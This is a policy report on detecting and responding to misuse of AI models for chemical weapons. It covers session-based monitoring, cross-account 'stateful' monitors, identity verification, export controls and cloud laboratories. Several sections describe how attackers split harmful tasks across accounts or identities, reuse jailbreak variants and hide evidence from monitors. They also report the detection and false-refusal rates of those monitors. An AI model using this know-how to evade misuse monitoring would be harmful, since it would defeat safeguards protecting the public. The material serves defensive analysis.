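Suppose an expert has listed five components, A to E, and the developer reviews any account that has obtained three of them. After each session, the monitor writes five digits, with a 1 for each component that the answers supplied. A user has four relevant sessions:

| Session | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
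| Third | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Combined record | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The system combines the rows with a logical "or", so a component gets a 1 in the combined record if it has a 1 in any session. The sessions 10000, 00100, 00100 and 00010 therefore combine to 10110, which is three of the five components and triggers a review. The third session changes nothing because the user already had C. A system that added up suspicion scores would have counted C twice, so it could flag someone just for returning to the same homework problem.

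Now suppose the user is a toxicologist who studies accidental poisoning. She needs A to interpret a laboratory result, C for a lecture and its follow-up, and D for a safety assessment. Her record is also 10110. The record is accurate, because she did obtain all three components, but nothing in it distinguishes her from someone working towards a weapon.

The problem gets worse over time because a combined record of this kind only grows. Suppose each session of a legitimate chemist has a 1% chance of supplying any given component, independently of the others. The chance that the record contains at least three of the five components is about 5% after 20 sessions and about 98% after 200. With these figures, the developer would eventually review almost every chemist who used the product regularly. The same calculation applies if the 1% represents mistakes by the model that marks the answers, since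 a wrong mark also stays in the record.

A developer could reduce this problem by letting old marks expire, though this would lower recall somewhat. It could also give more weight to components that few people need, or require a higher count before flagging accounts with long histories of consistent work. Each change would need testing on legitimate specialists as well as on attack scenarios, because a rule that seems fair for the average user may flag most members of a small profession.

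A flag should therefore start an inquiry. The reviewer can read the sessions behind each mark, check whether the answers supplied the components, and see whether the account's other activity fits an ordinary project. In the toxicologist's case, the lecture notes and the laboratory result may settle the matter. If the record is still ambiguous, the developer can ask for proof of identity or employment.

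The developer need not suspend the account in the meantime. The record also shows which components are missing, so the developer could temporarily apply stricter screening to B and E alone. The toxicologist could continue nearly all her work, while someone with a harmful project would find it harder to complete the set. A suspicion score doesn't allow such a narrow response because it doesn't show what a user still lacks.

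### How far the evidence covers chemistry

Isak and Dressman tested phishing (using fake messages to steal passwords) and the assembly of an incendiary device, and left chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to future work. Brown and colleagues used biology and cybersecurity questions, and Azarafrooz used office and software scenarios. Pramod and colleagues used general agent tasks and did not report separate results for chemistry. None of the four studies measured how well its monitor would recognise a chemical weapons project or how often it would flag a working chemist.

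*ChemMat-AgentSafetyBench* (Yao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant chemistry test. Simulated chemistry and materials agents under attack released complete hazardous procedures in 25.6% of runs. With the defences tested, which included general protections for agents and checks designed for chemistry, the rate was between 9.2% and 22.5%. However, each run covers one agent's workflow, so the results don't show whether a record of a user's separate conversations would work. Yao and colleagues also did not check whether the procedures would succeed in a laboratory.

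Developers can borrow the designs from this research, but not the accuracy figures. Three studies in different fields found that memory helps, and the reason applies equally to chemistry. False-positive rates are much less likely to carry over, because a great many chemists need several components that could appear on a weapons list, while few people outside crime or security work need a fake login page and a way to send it to strangers.

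A chemical component list would also be difficult to write and store. Its entries would have to be specific enough to suggest weapons work and common enough to catch different approaches to the same goal. The list would show what a weapons project requires, so developers would have to protect it as carefully as the knowledge they are trying to withhold. Government experts might have to help write it, as they did for Anthropic's nuclear classifier.

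A molecule submitted to a retrosynthesis tool can be matched reliably against a list or a chemical family, whereas a model has to interpret a written answer. None of the four studies used this advantage. A vendor that offers both chat and design tools could enter matches from both into the same record, which would make some of the marks more dependable. The vendor would still need to know how many legitimate customers accumulate the same marks.

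A developer could run a monitor silently for several months on the accounts of known chemists, including specialists in pesticides, toxicology and protection against chemical weapons. This would show how many specialists a given threshold sends to review, and so whether the developer has enough reviewers to treat each case fairly. It would not show how many attackers the monitor misses. Anthropic's researchers did something similar before a new exchange classifier affected any users, when they measured what it would have refused.

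## Linking accounts and checking who is asking

In a silent trial on the accounts of known chemists, the developer knows who is behind each account. It usually doesn't know this in a live service, so a record meant to cover one user actually covers one account.

Suppose again that a developer reviews any record with three of five components. One person has obtained A and C through one account and D through another. The records are 10100 and 00010, so neither leads to a review, although together they make 10110. The opposite mistake happens when three colleagues share a laboratory's account and each asks about one component for separate work. Their joint record is 10110, which leads to a review although none of them was collecting components.

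Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes one account that turned out to be a reseller's relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers. It also describes a group of drone developers with nine accounts. They used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work, so a reviewer who opened any of those eight would have found nothing wrong.

A developer can respond by looking across accounts for requests that belong together, or by finding out who its users are. Each approach makes up for some of the other's weaknesses.

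### Grouping requests across accounts

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, published in May 2026, presents a monitor that groups requests by content. Its lead researcher, Davis Brown, also led the work on the buffer of suspicious requests, which followed one user at a time. The new monitor works in four steps:

1. An ordinary monitor gives each request, together with its conversation so far, a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
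2. The system converts the same text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It adds the request to the group with the most similar average embedding, or starts a new group if none is similar enough.
3. Each group keeps its most suspicious requests and discards duplicates.
4. If the new request looks suspicious, or the group has accumulated enough evidence, a language model examines the request alongside the group's most suspicious earlier ones. It then allows or refuses the new request.

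A group has enough evidence when its highest scores add up to more than a set total and enough of them are above a minimum. To use invented figures, a service might refuse any single request that scores 0.9 or higher, and send a group of requests to the stronger judge when its five highest scores total more than 2.5. If five accounts send related requests that score 0.6, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, each score is well below 0.9, but they total 2.6, so the service sends the requests to the judge together.

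The groups also make the method fast enough for live use. If a service has 100,000 earlier conversations in 500 groups (these numbers are also invented), it compares a new request with 500 group averages. Regrouping everything would mean comparing about 5 billion pairs of conversations. In the researchers' tests, about 99% of requests took little longer than with an ordinary monitor, because the stronger judge seldom had to run.

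### The cyber-security test

The researchers split each simulated cyber-attack among several agents and hid the pieces in a stream of harmless conversations with coding and web agents. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. Both monitors used the same language model, so the comparison isolates the effect of looking across accounts.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
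|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 85% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85% | 4.30% |

The stateful monitor did better at both traffic levels, and the researchers report that it also caught attacks about 30% earlier. They found that its advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. In the published figures, this difficulty appears mainly in the number of false refusals. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the stateful monitor had to refuse 4.3% of the harmless ones, or about 1,170 of 27,200, to catch 85% of campaigns. Real services have a far smaller share of harmful traffic, so a developer would need to filter out most ordinary conversations before grouping the rest.

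Six testers then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months. They could see all of its scores and groups. The monitor also caught repeated jailbreak attempts, because attackers reused variants of the same prompt under different accounts. The testers found that ambiguous requests could stay in a group's memory and cause false alarms. The researchers changed the design in response, but they say a sufficiently determined attacker can still hide evidence from the monitor.

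The method would face a harder test in chemistry because the monitor groups requests by meaning, regardless of who sent them. A group might contain 200 students with the same assignment, or pesticide chemists at competing companies who use the same technical vocabulary. One worrying request could make the next chemist's ordinary question look like part of a campaign. If the question were refused, the chemist would have no way of knowing that strangers' requests were the reason. A developer should therefore treat a match between accounts as a reason to look for other links, such as shared payment details, before treating the accounts as one user.

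Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that no monitor they tested could reliably stop split tasks at an acceptable rate of false refusals when the service could not link the identities involved. They concluded that such a service needs further evidence or controls, such as reliable identity checks or a cost for opening new accounts.

### What a stated purpose is worth

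Learning more about the user matters most for requests that are neither clearly harmless nor clearly harmful. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues that a system without this context will refuse some legitimate users and help some harmful ones. It proposes that the system detect such requests and obtain real-world information about the user before deciding whether to answer.

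The user's own explanation is the easiest information to obtain, but a user can easily invent a harmless purpose. The explanation still has some value because a reviewer can compare it with what the account does next. However, a developer shouldn't give an answer it would otherwise withhold based on the explanation alone.

The value of a check depends on how differently legitimate and harmful users perform on it. Suppose the middle band contains one harmful user for every 1,000 legitimate ones (all figures here are invented). If 95% of each group offer a legitimate purpose when asked, their answers don't help the developer tell them apart. If the developer instead verifies identity and employment, and 80% of legitimate users pass but only 4% of harmful ones do, those who pass will include one harmful user for every 20,000 legitimate ones.

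Failing the check is only weak evidence that a user is harmful. In the same example, about 200 of the 1,000 legitimate users fail, and the one harmful user almost always does too, so more than 99% of those who fail are innocent. They may have no employer, or one that the developer can't confirm. Failure is a good reason to withhold specialist help for the moment, but not to accuse anyone.

A developer can confirm the person's identity, ask the institution whether the person works there, and check whether the account's activity over time fits the institution's work. All three kinds of evidence are harder to invent than an explanation. A consistent record takes effort to fake, but new users don't have one, and a developer shouldn't hold that against them.

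People can answer truthfully about their purpose and still be contributing to a weapons programme without knowing it. Anthropic's misuse report cites the Soviet biological weapons programme Biopreparat, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom assumed their research was basic or defensive. They could have passed an identity check and stated their purpose sincerely. Checking them individually would have revealed nothing about the programme, but knowing about the institution might have.

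### The OPCW group's misuse indicators

Reviewers need to know which activity warrants such checks. The OPCW working group wants a list of misuse indicators compiled, and it identified four kinds of observable sign for that list.

| Indicator | Why it is not proof | What a reviewer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Requests about scheduled chemicals or highly toxic structures without a legitimate purpose | Lawful research also involves such chemicals | Whether the user's institution does such work |
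| Repeated or escalating high-risk use of chemical design or retrosynthesis tools | Research becomes more detailed as it progresses | The sessions behind the pattern, in order |
| Anonymised or proxy access for sensitive tasks | People and companies also hide their network addresses for privacy or security | Whether the user will confirm their identity privately |
| Rapid work on new precursors or intermediates without a clear commercial or research reason | Design software exists to produce many candidates quickly | Whether the work fits a project that the organisation can document |

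Two of the indicators depend on whether the user has a legitimate reason, which is what the reviewer is trying to find out. One is a request about a scheduled chemical with no legitimate purpose, and the other involves new precursors with no "commercial or research justification". Software can detect the activity but can't observe that a reason is missing, so in practice a person has to investigate.

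Several indicators together are stronger evidence than one, but they may all have the same innocent cause. A pesticide company that sends its traffic through a private network could show all four indicators just because of its business.

The OPCW group drew the indicators from research on AI-assisted chemistry, a general review of AI risks and draft US guidance on managing misuse. It described the list as a "living resource" that should change with the technology and expert advice. It did not report testing how many harmful or legitimate users each indicator would flag. Developers could supply some of this data by counting how often each indicator flags verified chemists.

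The group also included unintentional misuse, which can come from a mistake, a lack of awareness or too little expertise. A student who unknowingly asks a retrosynthesis tool for a controlled chemical may need only an explanation of the law. An indicator that prompts a conversation with a supervisor could be useful here, but automatically reporting the student to the police could do serious damage.

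### Responding to a flag

The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers usually match the response to the severity of the threat. Possible responses differ mainly in how much they burden an innocent user and how easily the developer can reverse them.

| Response | What it achieves | Cost to an innocent user |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Withholds one answer immediately | A lost answer, often without a useful explanation |
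| Safer model | Continues to help, with less uplift | A weaker answer, which may be useless for specialist work |
| Human review | Brings context and judgement to an unclear case | Delay, and a stranger's access to private work |
| Request for verification | Adds evidence from outside the conversation | Disclosure of personal documents; some users can't comply |
| Suspension | Stops further use through the known accounts | Loss of work, perhaps for a whole team |
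| Referral to authorities | Brings in investigators who can look beyond the service | A possible investigation and damage to a career |

Software can reasonably choose the responses at the top of the table, because a mistake does little harm and the user can try again. A person should normally decide on suspensions and should always decide on referrals. But if someone appears close to completing a harmful project, delay could be dangerous, so a developer may have to suspend the account first and investigate afterwards, with a quick appeal for the user.

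Switching to a safer model works only if that model really provides less help. Anthropic reports one biological case in which its classifiers confined a researcher to its weakest models. The company estimates that these models gave mostly clerical assistance and little uplift. This is the developer's own judgement of a single case, but it supports the idea that a safer model can still give some help, unlike a refusal, without giving much uplift. The choice of fallback model has to change as models improve, because today's fallback may be more capable than last year's best model.

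Human reviewers are slower than software but better at unclear cases. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service has authorised employees assess flagged content when the automated system isn't confident enough or the context is complex. For chemistry, at least one reviewer should understand the field. Someone without that training may find an ordinary toxicology project alarming, or miss the detail that makes another project worrying.

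A developer can investigate a request even after blocking it. Anthropic did this when its classifier blocked the virus grant application described earlier, and found a platform that served dozens of researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. That discovery mattered more than the answer the request might have produced.

Police or a national authority receiving a referral would need the relevant exchanges, an explanation of why they suggest a prohibited purpose, and any evidence against that interpretation, not just a suspicion score. They may also have information that the developer lacks, such as records of a purchase or an earlier investigation. Without clear referral criteria, a cautious company could send the authorities so many weak cases that a serious one gets little attention.

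### What developers report about bans

Anthropic's September report covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026 and describes operations that the company disrupted. It defines a weapons operation as disrupted once the company has banned every account it could link to the people involved. This definition depends on linking accounts, because the company can't ban an account that it has failed to connect to the rest.

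In one biological case, a banned operator regained access within days and was using new accounts within weeks. In another case, people in Yemen developing guided rockets had already built simulation software that did not depend on Claude. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests, but they received some help before the ban. These cases suggest that bans are useful mainly for interrupting a project and making further work harder.

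The company also shared information with authorities, other AI developers and other partners. Sharing can help stop activity that a ban on one service misses, since several of the groups used more than one company's models. But if one developer wrongly reports a chemist and others act on the report, the chemist could lose access to several products without knowing where the accusation came from.

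Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in its biological cases intended harm. It withheld their names and institutions because publishing them could expose the scientists to harm. Two cases involved toxins, which can fall under the Chemical Weapons Convention even though living things produce them. Anthropic banned both users for violating its rules on where people may use its models, so the bans do not show what the research was for.

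Anthropic concludes from these cases that classifiers can't reliably determine intent in highly technical dual-use work. It now argues that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities. Anthropic chose the cases itself and sells access to the models, so the cases aren't a neutral test of that policy. Still, its argument is consistent with the fact that classifiers have access to the text of a request but not the purpose behind it.

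### Verified access for scientists

Current programmes usually verify an organisation as well as a person. Applicants to OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* must have a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply on behalf of the proposed users, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. OpenAI may ask for further documents. Comparing the stated purpose with the institution's mission makes it easier to check, because a plausible project description is not enough.

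OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives selected institutions more detailed answers in dual-use areas. The company considers their biosafety and security controls and the intended use. It still blocks these users from getting answers associated with weaponisation and monitors for abuse, which provides some protection if a verified user starts misusing the model or loses control of an account.

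OpenAI also restricts GPT-Rosalind, a specialised life sciences model. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026), OpenAI released the model in April only to selected enterprise customers with legitimate research and strong security and governance. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* also gives defensive and public-health projects free access to the model.

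In 2025, Anthropic exempted some users from its classifiers' restrictions on outputs after staff had examined each organisation's legitimacy, compliance with company policies and information security. Its newer Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Claude models with safeguards that Anthropic describes as more permissive for biology-related work. *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1*, a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, describes the programme as invite-only.

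It is less clear where chemists fit into these arrangements. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* explains that a principal investigator, who leads a research group, can qualify for the plan through an academic or nonprofit institution and then add lab members. But for now, biology and chemistry researchers on the plan can use only the Opus-class models. Anthropic is working with the US government on a programme that would give life sciences professionals access to the more capable Mythos-class models, and has enrolled the first participants. That programme may cover chemists who work on medicines but not those who work on industrial safety or materials.

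Cyber-security has a more developed example in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which replaced its single level of access with three tiers for vetted professionals in October 2026. A chemical programme could use tiers to give a toxicologist fuller answers about poisoning without also helping them produce toxic chemicals. This would limit the damage if the developer approved the wrong person.

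### Privacy, suspicion and unequal access

Verifying users' identities creates new sensitive records. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reports that, depending on the method, Anthropic could store a scan of a government identity document, a photograph or video of the user, and measurements of their face. Combined with a history of chemistry questions, those records could reveal the user's employer, health worries or unpublished inventions.

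A lack of identity checks can also hurt legitimate users. Techzine reports that the US government blocked foreign users from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Anthropic had no immediate way to verify who its users were, so it withdrew both models. Identity checks could have kept the models available to people the order didn't cover, although they would also have made it easier to enforce restrictions by nationality.

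Monitoring reduces privacy further. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires data retention for those enrolled, except for some organisations that already have exemptions. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that access controls without detailed monitoring may suit people who handle sensitive or classified information. But if the developer doesn't keep the exchanges, it can't build a record across sessions, and it has to trust the user's institution to notice misuse by its own staff.

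Developers can also suspect users because of where they work. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with the institutions of states it considers adversarial and found about 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, although some had notable dual-use potential. An institution's connections may justify a closer look, but a developer that assumed its researchers were weapons scientists would usually be wrong.

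Unequal access is harder to correct because the checks cause it. A large university has a website, compliance staff and someone who can answer a developer's questions. An independent chemist may have none of these, and a laboratory in a poorer country may not be able to afford an enterprise contract. If, to use invented figures, 90% of legitimate applicants from large institutions pass a check but only 30% of legitimate independent applicants do, the independent applicants are seven times as likely to be turned away. Free programmes reduce the cost of use, but they don't help applicants who lack documents or live in countries the company doesn't serve.

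Identity checks make replacement accounts harder to get, help a developer connect separate records, and make bans more likely to last. They can't detect every dishonest employee of a genuine institution, and they don't apply to models that people run on their own machines. Their security benefit is also hard to measure, because a developer can't tell how many of the applicants it rejects would have caused harm.

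On balance, the case for verification is strong for detailed help in the middle band and weak for ordinary chemistry. A student shouldn't have to show a passport to ask about acids, and the small security gain wouldn't justify keeping a database of everyone who asks. For specialist help, developers could accept several kinds of evidence, including a recommendation from a professional society or confirmation from the national authority that implements the treaty. An outside verifier could tell the developer that an applicant had passed without sharing the identity documents. Applicants who fail should be able to appeal to a person with chemical expertise, since many will be legitimate scientists whose circumstances the form didn't cover.

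## Export controls, chemical suppliers and remote laboratories

An AI developer that verifies its users learns who they are, but not what they buy afterwards. Anyone who wants to act on chemical advice needs materials, equipment and somewhere to work. Governments controlled trade in such materials and equipment long before chat models existed, but they designed the controls mainly for goods shipped across borders. A model's answer, or an experiment ordered from a remote laboratory, may involve no shipment.

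### What triggers each control

One sale can trigger some of these controls without triggering the rest.

| Control | What triggers it | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty declaration | Making, using or trading scheduled chemicals in the amounts the treaty specifies, or running certain plants | The company reports to its government, which reports to the OPCW |
| Treaty inspection | A declared site, or another state's formal request | OPCW inspectors and the host government |
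| Export licence | Export of an item on a national control list | The exporter applies and a licensing authority decides |
| Catch-all control | A known or suspected weapons use of an unlisted item | The exporter, or an authority that warns it |
| Intangible technology transfer rules | Sending controlled knowledge or software abroad, or giving technical help | Whoever sends or gives it |
| Customer check | An order or inquiry | The supplier |

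Treaty declarations depend on national law, because governments submit them to the OPCW using figures they get from companies. The OPCW (2026) reported that 131 of the treaty's 193 member states had laws covering all the initial measures it looks for. Another 36 had laws covering some of them, and 26 had either adopted no such law or supplied no information.

Exporting and importing states both declare their trade in scheduled chemicals, so the OPCW can compare the figures. If country X declares that it sent 40 tonnes of a chemical to country Y, and Y declares that it received 25 (invented figures), the missing 15 tonnes need an explanation. There may be an ordinary one, such as a ship that left in December and arrived in January. The comparisons take more work than they should because, according to the OPCW working group on AI, nearly a third of the roughly 90 states that submit declarations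 use non-standard formats, some of them handwritten, and staff have to type in the data. Declarations can range from half a page to more than 2,000 pages.

*Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem*, a 2025 paper by Brockmann, Héau and Maletta of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes the Australia Group, an informal group that coordinates export controls on chemical and biological items. Its 43 participants include the EU and every EU member state. The group keeps common lists of weapons precursors, dual-use manufacturing equipment, and related software and technology. These lists overlap with the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which set out the chemicals a state must declare, but they are used to decide which exports need a licence. They have no legal force until each participant writes them into its own law. The EU has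 merged them with the lists of other export control groups in its 2021 dual-use regulation, which many countries outside the Australia Group have adopted or used as a model.

No list can include everything useful to a weapons maker, so these laws also contain a catch-all control, which covers unlisted goods when someone knows or suspects a weapons use. Under the EU regulation, an exporter needs a licence if its national authority has warned it of a possible chemical weapons use. An exporter that becomes aware of such a use on its own must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. British law also applies the control when an exporter has grounds for suspicion, and EU members may do the same. The US Export Administration Regulations define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, so an exporter can't avoid the rule by deliberately not asking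 about a likely weapons use.

Rules on intangible technology transfer cover the export of knowledge, software or technical help. The Australia Group defines technology as the specific information necessary to develop, produce or use a product. This includes technical data, such as plans, formulae and manuals, and technical assistance, such as training and consulting. Emailing a controlled manual abroad can therefore require a licence, just as posting it would. The rules generally exempt basic scientific research and information in the public domain. These exemptions protect ordinary science, but they also mean that export controls can cover a company's unpublished process while doing little about published knowledge, such as the contents of a textbook.

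Suppliers can check their customers whether or not a sale requires a licence. In February 2025, participants at an OPCW workshop in Nairobi agreed on draft "Know Your Customer" guidelines for the chemical supply chain, and experts nominated by member states reviewed the draft that December. The OPCW intends the guidelines for states with limited resources and for small and medium-sized companies. Exporters with more staff usually have an internal compliance programme, which sets out responsibilities, procedures, training and regular reviews. The EU and two other export control groups have published guidance on such programmes, but Brockmann and colleagues had found none from the Australia Group as of May 2025.

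### One order for substance A

Suppose a manufacturer in country X receives an order for 30 tonnes of substance A from a company in country Y. A is on X's control list, but it is mostly used to make ordinary industrial products, and the buyer claims to make one of them.

The manufacturer first classifies A. Its compliance officer matches A to an entry on the control list, perhaps with list-checking software, and concludes that the sale needs a licence. If the officer mistakenly concluded that A was not on the list, nobody would apply for one, and the licensing authority would probably never hear of the order.

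The manufacturer next does an end-user check, asking who will use A, where, for what purpose, and whether anyone will resell it. The buyer signs a statement, and the manufacturer compares it with what it can find out independently. The company exists and the delivery address is a working plant, but its published output would need only about 10 tonnes of A a year. The buyer says the other 20 tonnes are for two sister plants. The manufacturer can confirm that all three plants have the same owner, but it can't see what the sister plants make or have in stock.

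The manufacturer applies for a licence and includes its doubts about the quantity. X's licensing authority can consult intelligence agencies and check earlier applications and the refusals that other Australia Group participants have reported. Participants have agreed to consult one another before approving a sale that another participant has refused, which makes it harder for a buyer refused in one country to place the same order in another. In this case, the authority finds that another participant once refused a sale to one of the sister plants. It licenses 10 tonnes for the first plant and refuses the rest.

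At delivery, customs officers compare the goods and papers with the licence, and the buyer confirms receipt. If A is also a scheduled chemical, the shipment is later included in the yearly totals that X and Y declare to the OPCW.

| Party | What it learns | What does not reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | The order, the buyer's explanation and some business records | The earlier refusal and the reasons for it |
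| X's licensing authority | The application, other countries' refusals and any intelligence | Suspicious inquiries that suppliers declined and never reported |
| Customs | The shipment and its licence | Why the authority refused the other 20 tonnes |
| Y's government | The import and the buyer's local records | X's doubts, unless X shares them |
| OPCW | National totals, months later, and inspection results | The individual order and the buyer's statement |
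| AI developer | Any questions that the buyer's staff asked a model | The order, the refusal and the delivery |

The earlier refusal is the most useful fact in the case, but the manufacturer doesn't know about it and may see nothing wrong if the same sister plant orders an unlisted chemical a month later. The authority may have good reason to keep its evidence secret, but it can still trigger the catch-all control by warning the manufacturer that further sales to that plant need a licence.

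Suppliers also need to report suspicious inquiries to the authority. Turning one down protects the supplier, but the buyer can approach someone else, and the authority learns about the attempt only if the supplier reports it. Brockmann and colleagues list information about such inquiries among the benefits governments can get from regular contact with companies. A short report takes a supplier little effort, and the authority may already have others about the same buyer.

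The controls are strongest in a case like this, where a listed chemical crosses a border and an authority has reason to doubt the recipient. If A were not on any list, the sale would need a licence only if the manufacturer or the authority had grounds to suspect a weapons use. If the buyer and the manufacturer were both in country X, there would be no export to license. The treaty still obliges X to prevent prohibited uses within its territory, but the extent of any checks would depend on X's domestic law and on the supplier. Suppliers therefore have good reason to ask domestic customers the same questions they ask foreign ones.

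### Commercial cover in Iraq

In the 1980s, Iraq made procurement for its chemical weapons programme look like ordinary trade. The organisation that ran the programme's main production site called itself the State Establishment for Pesticide Production and ordered chemicals and equipment from foreign companies under that name. Many governments did not yet require a licence for such sales. Each supplier saw its own part of what looked like an industrial project.

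Most of the evidence that exposed Iraq's chemical weapons programme came from outside the trade records. In 1984, experts sent by the UN Secretary-General confirmed that chemical weapons had been used against Iranian forces. Governments then found that Iraq had bought much of its material through ordinary trade, and in 1985 Australia brought exporting countries together to coordinate their controls, forming what became the Australia Group. The full extent of the programme emerged only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council sent inspectors who could enter sites, examine documents and question staff. They could compare Iraq's account with physical evidence and with information from the supplier countries.

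Today's controls would make the same purchases harder, since more of the goods now need licences and governments tell one another about refusals. But a licensing officer still has to judge whether a buyer's business is real, and a state can give an organisation real offices, staff and products. The officer therefore needs evidence that didn't come from the buyer, such as another government's refusal or an inspector's report.

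The Iraqi case also shows that a prosecution can depend heavily on what a supplier knew. In 2005, a Dutch court convicted a trader who had sold chemicals to Iraq of complicity in war crimes. It acquitted him of complicity in genocide because prosecutors had not proved that he knew of the genocidal intent. Records of a supplier's questions and the buyer's answers can therefore matter years after the sale.

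When Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, it had to declare its chemical industry, a treaty obligation Iraq had not yet been under. The OPCW used Syria's declarations to challenge its account, and staff spent more than 11 years trying to resolve gaps and inconsistencies. According to the OPCW, they consistently reported that Syria's first declaration was neither accurate nor complete.

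Syria's declarations gave inspectors good grounds to keep asking questions for a decade, but the inspectors needed physical access to establish the truth. After the Syrian government fell in December 2024, the new authorities promised to cooperate, and from March 2025 OPCW teams visited more than 20 locations and collected 19 samples and over 6,000 documents. They concluded that Syria might have to declare several of the sites. In January 2026, a team went to a location near Aleppo where it expected to find 75 undeclared cylinders, but they were gone. Syrian officials said that someone had removed them in December and reportedly destroyed them at a scrapyard.

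### Lists that follow events

In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned a former Russian intelligence officer and his daughter with a Novichok nerve agent. The schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention did not cover this group of chemicals at the time. In November 2019, the member states changed the schedules for the first time, agreeing to add four entries to Schedule 1. The additions were based on one proposal from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and another from Russia. They took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack.

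The attack was already illegal under the treaty's general purpose criterion. The amendment extended declaration and inspection duties to the new entries, and it gave customs officers and software specific entries to check against. Export control lists need separate updates, so a change to the treaty's schedules doesn't automatically bring every related item under licensing.

Amending the lists took more than two years from when the attack became known, which is quick for a treaty with 193 members but very slow compared with software that proposes new molecules in minutes. A substance that nobody has used or reported can't prompt an amendment, and adding everything that a model predicts to be toxic would fill the lists with medicines, pesticides and molecules that nobody can make.

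The OPCW working group proposed that the organisation use AI to identify chemicals of concern before anyone uses them. This could shorten the delay if experts confirmed the most serious candidates and states agreed to act on them. But a list of likely future weapons would be dangerous if it leaked, so the OPCW would have to guard it closely, unlike the public schedules. In the meantime, the catch-all control is more practical for new substances because it depends on a substance's suspected use rather than its name.

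### How a remote laboratory changes the picture

A customer who orders an experiment from a cloud laboratory may not have to buy any chemicals, because the laboratory buys them, usually in bulk and for many customers. Suppose a laboratory orders 200 units of substance A for 40 customers (again, invented figures). A's supplier sees one order from a well-known company with a legitimate business. It can check the laboratory thoroughly and still learn nothing about the 40 customers whose experiments will use A. This is why the OPCW working group expects purchase records to give only a partial picture. The laboratory is now the only party that can check the end users.

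Few companies currently offer cloud laboratories. An April 2025 paper, described on the *Terrorism Risk Management* page of the US research organisation RAND, surveyed 15 such laboratories around the world and discussed how the technology could help people develop or spread chemical or biological weapons. The post *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* objects to inflated counts and warns that exaggerating the danger could alienate allies whom biosecurity needs. The count depends partly on the definition. The post quotes one from US government rules on screening DNA orders that requires varied capabilities "across the life sciences", so a laboratory that does only chemistry might not qualify.

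Even if RAND missed several providers, a government could contact every known one individually. Transcriptic, an early provider, had 40 people and a 22,000-square-foot building in Silicon Valley, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019). Its robotic laboratories were enclosed units about the size of a parking space, each with about 20 devices.

The present danger also has limits. Brockmann and colleagues argue that a cloud laboratory could help with development and testing, but that producing a weapon at scale would remain a significant hurdle and military-scale production without detection is highly unlikely. Customers still need laboratory experience to define an experiment properly and anticipate where it may fail. OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025) reports that members of its working group on AI agreed that automated synthesis of toxic chemicals still required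 substantial human expertise for reasons of cost, safety and scale, which limited the immediate risk of misuse. Both assessments are expert judgements, not measurements, and could change as the equipment improves.

### Which transfers need a licence

If the customer and the laboratory are in different countries, one project can involve several kinds of export. Brockmann and colleagues examine each in turn, and most of the uncertainty concerns non-physical transfers.

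| Step | What is transferred | Control that may apply | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer sends a sample | Goods | Licence if listed, catch-all if not | Little, since the ordinary rules for goods apply |
| Customer submits instructions | Technical data | Technology transfer rules | Whether the data are specific enough, which the SIPRI authors think unlikely |
| Customer uses the laboratory's design software | Access, without a copy | Software controls | Whether access counts as an export |
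| Laboratory staff help design the experiment | Advice | Technical assistance rules | How much help counts, and whether automated help does |
| Laboratory returns results | Technical data | Technology transfer rules | Whether the exemption for basic research applies |
| Laboratory ships a product | Goods | Licence if listed, catch-all if not | Little |

The laboratory can be an exporter at four of these steps and the customer at two. A small company that thinks of itself as a service provider may not realise that it exports anything. Brockmann and colleagues found that start-ups and other newcomers often know little about export controls and may have no compliance staff. They recommend that authorities approach such companies early, and cite US cloud laboratories that reported better customer vetting after working with the government.

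### Customer checks, job screening and logs

Cloud laboratories generally require customers to give personal details, a commercial or academic affiliation and payment information. The provider can verify these before accepting a job, much as an AI developer verifies applicants for specialist access. Brockmann and colleagues question how reliably a provider could verify and screen affiliations, and expect the requirement to hinder non-state groups more than states. Customer checks are therefore most useful against people without an institution behind them. To identify customers working for a state, the provider would need information from its own government about particular institutions.

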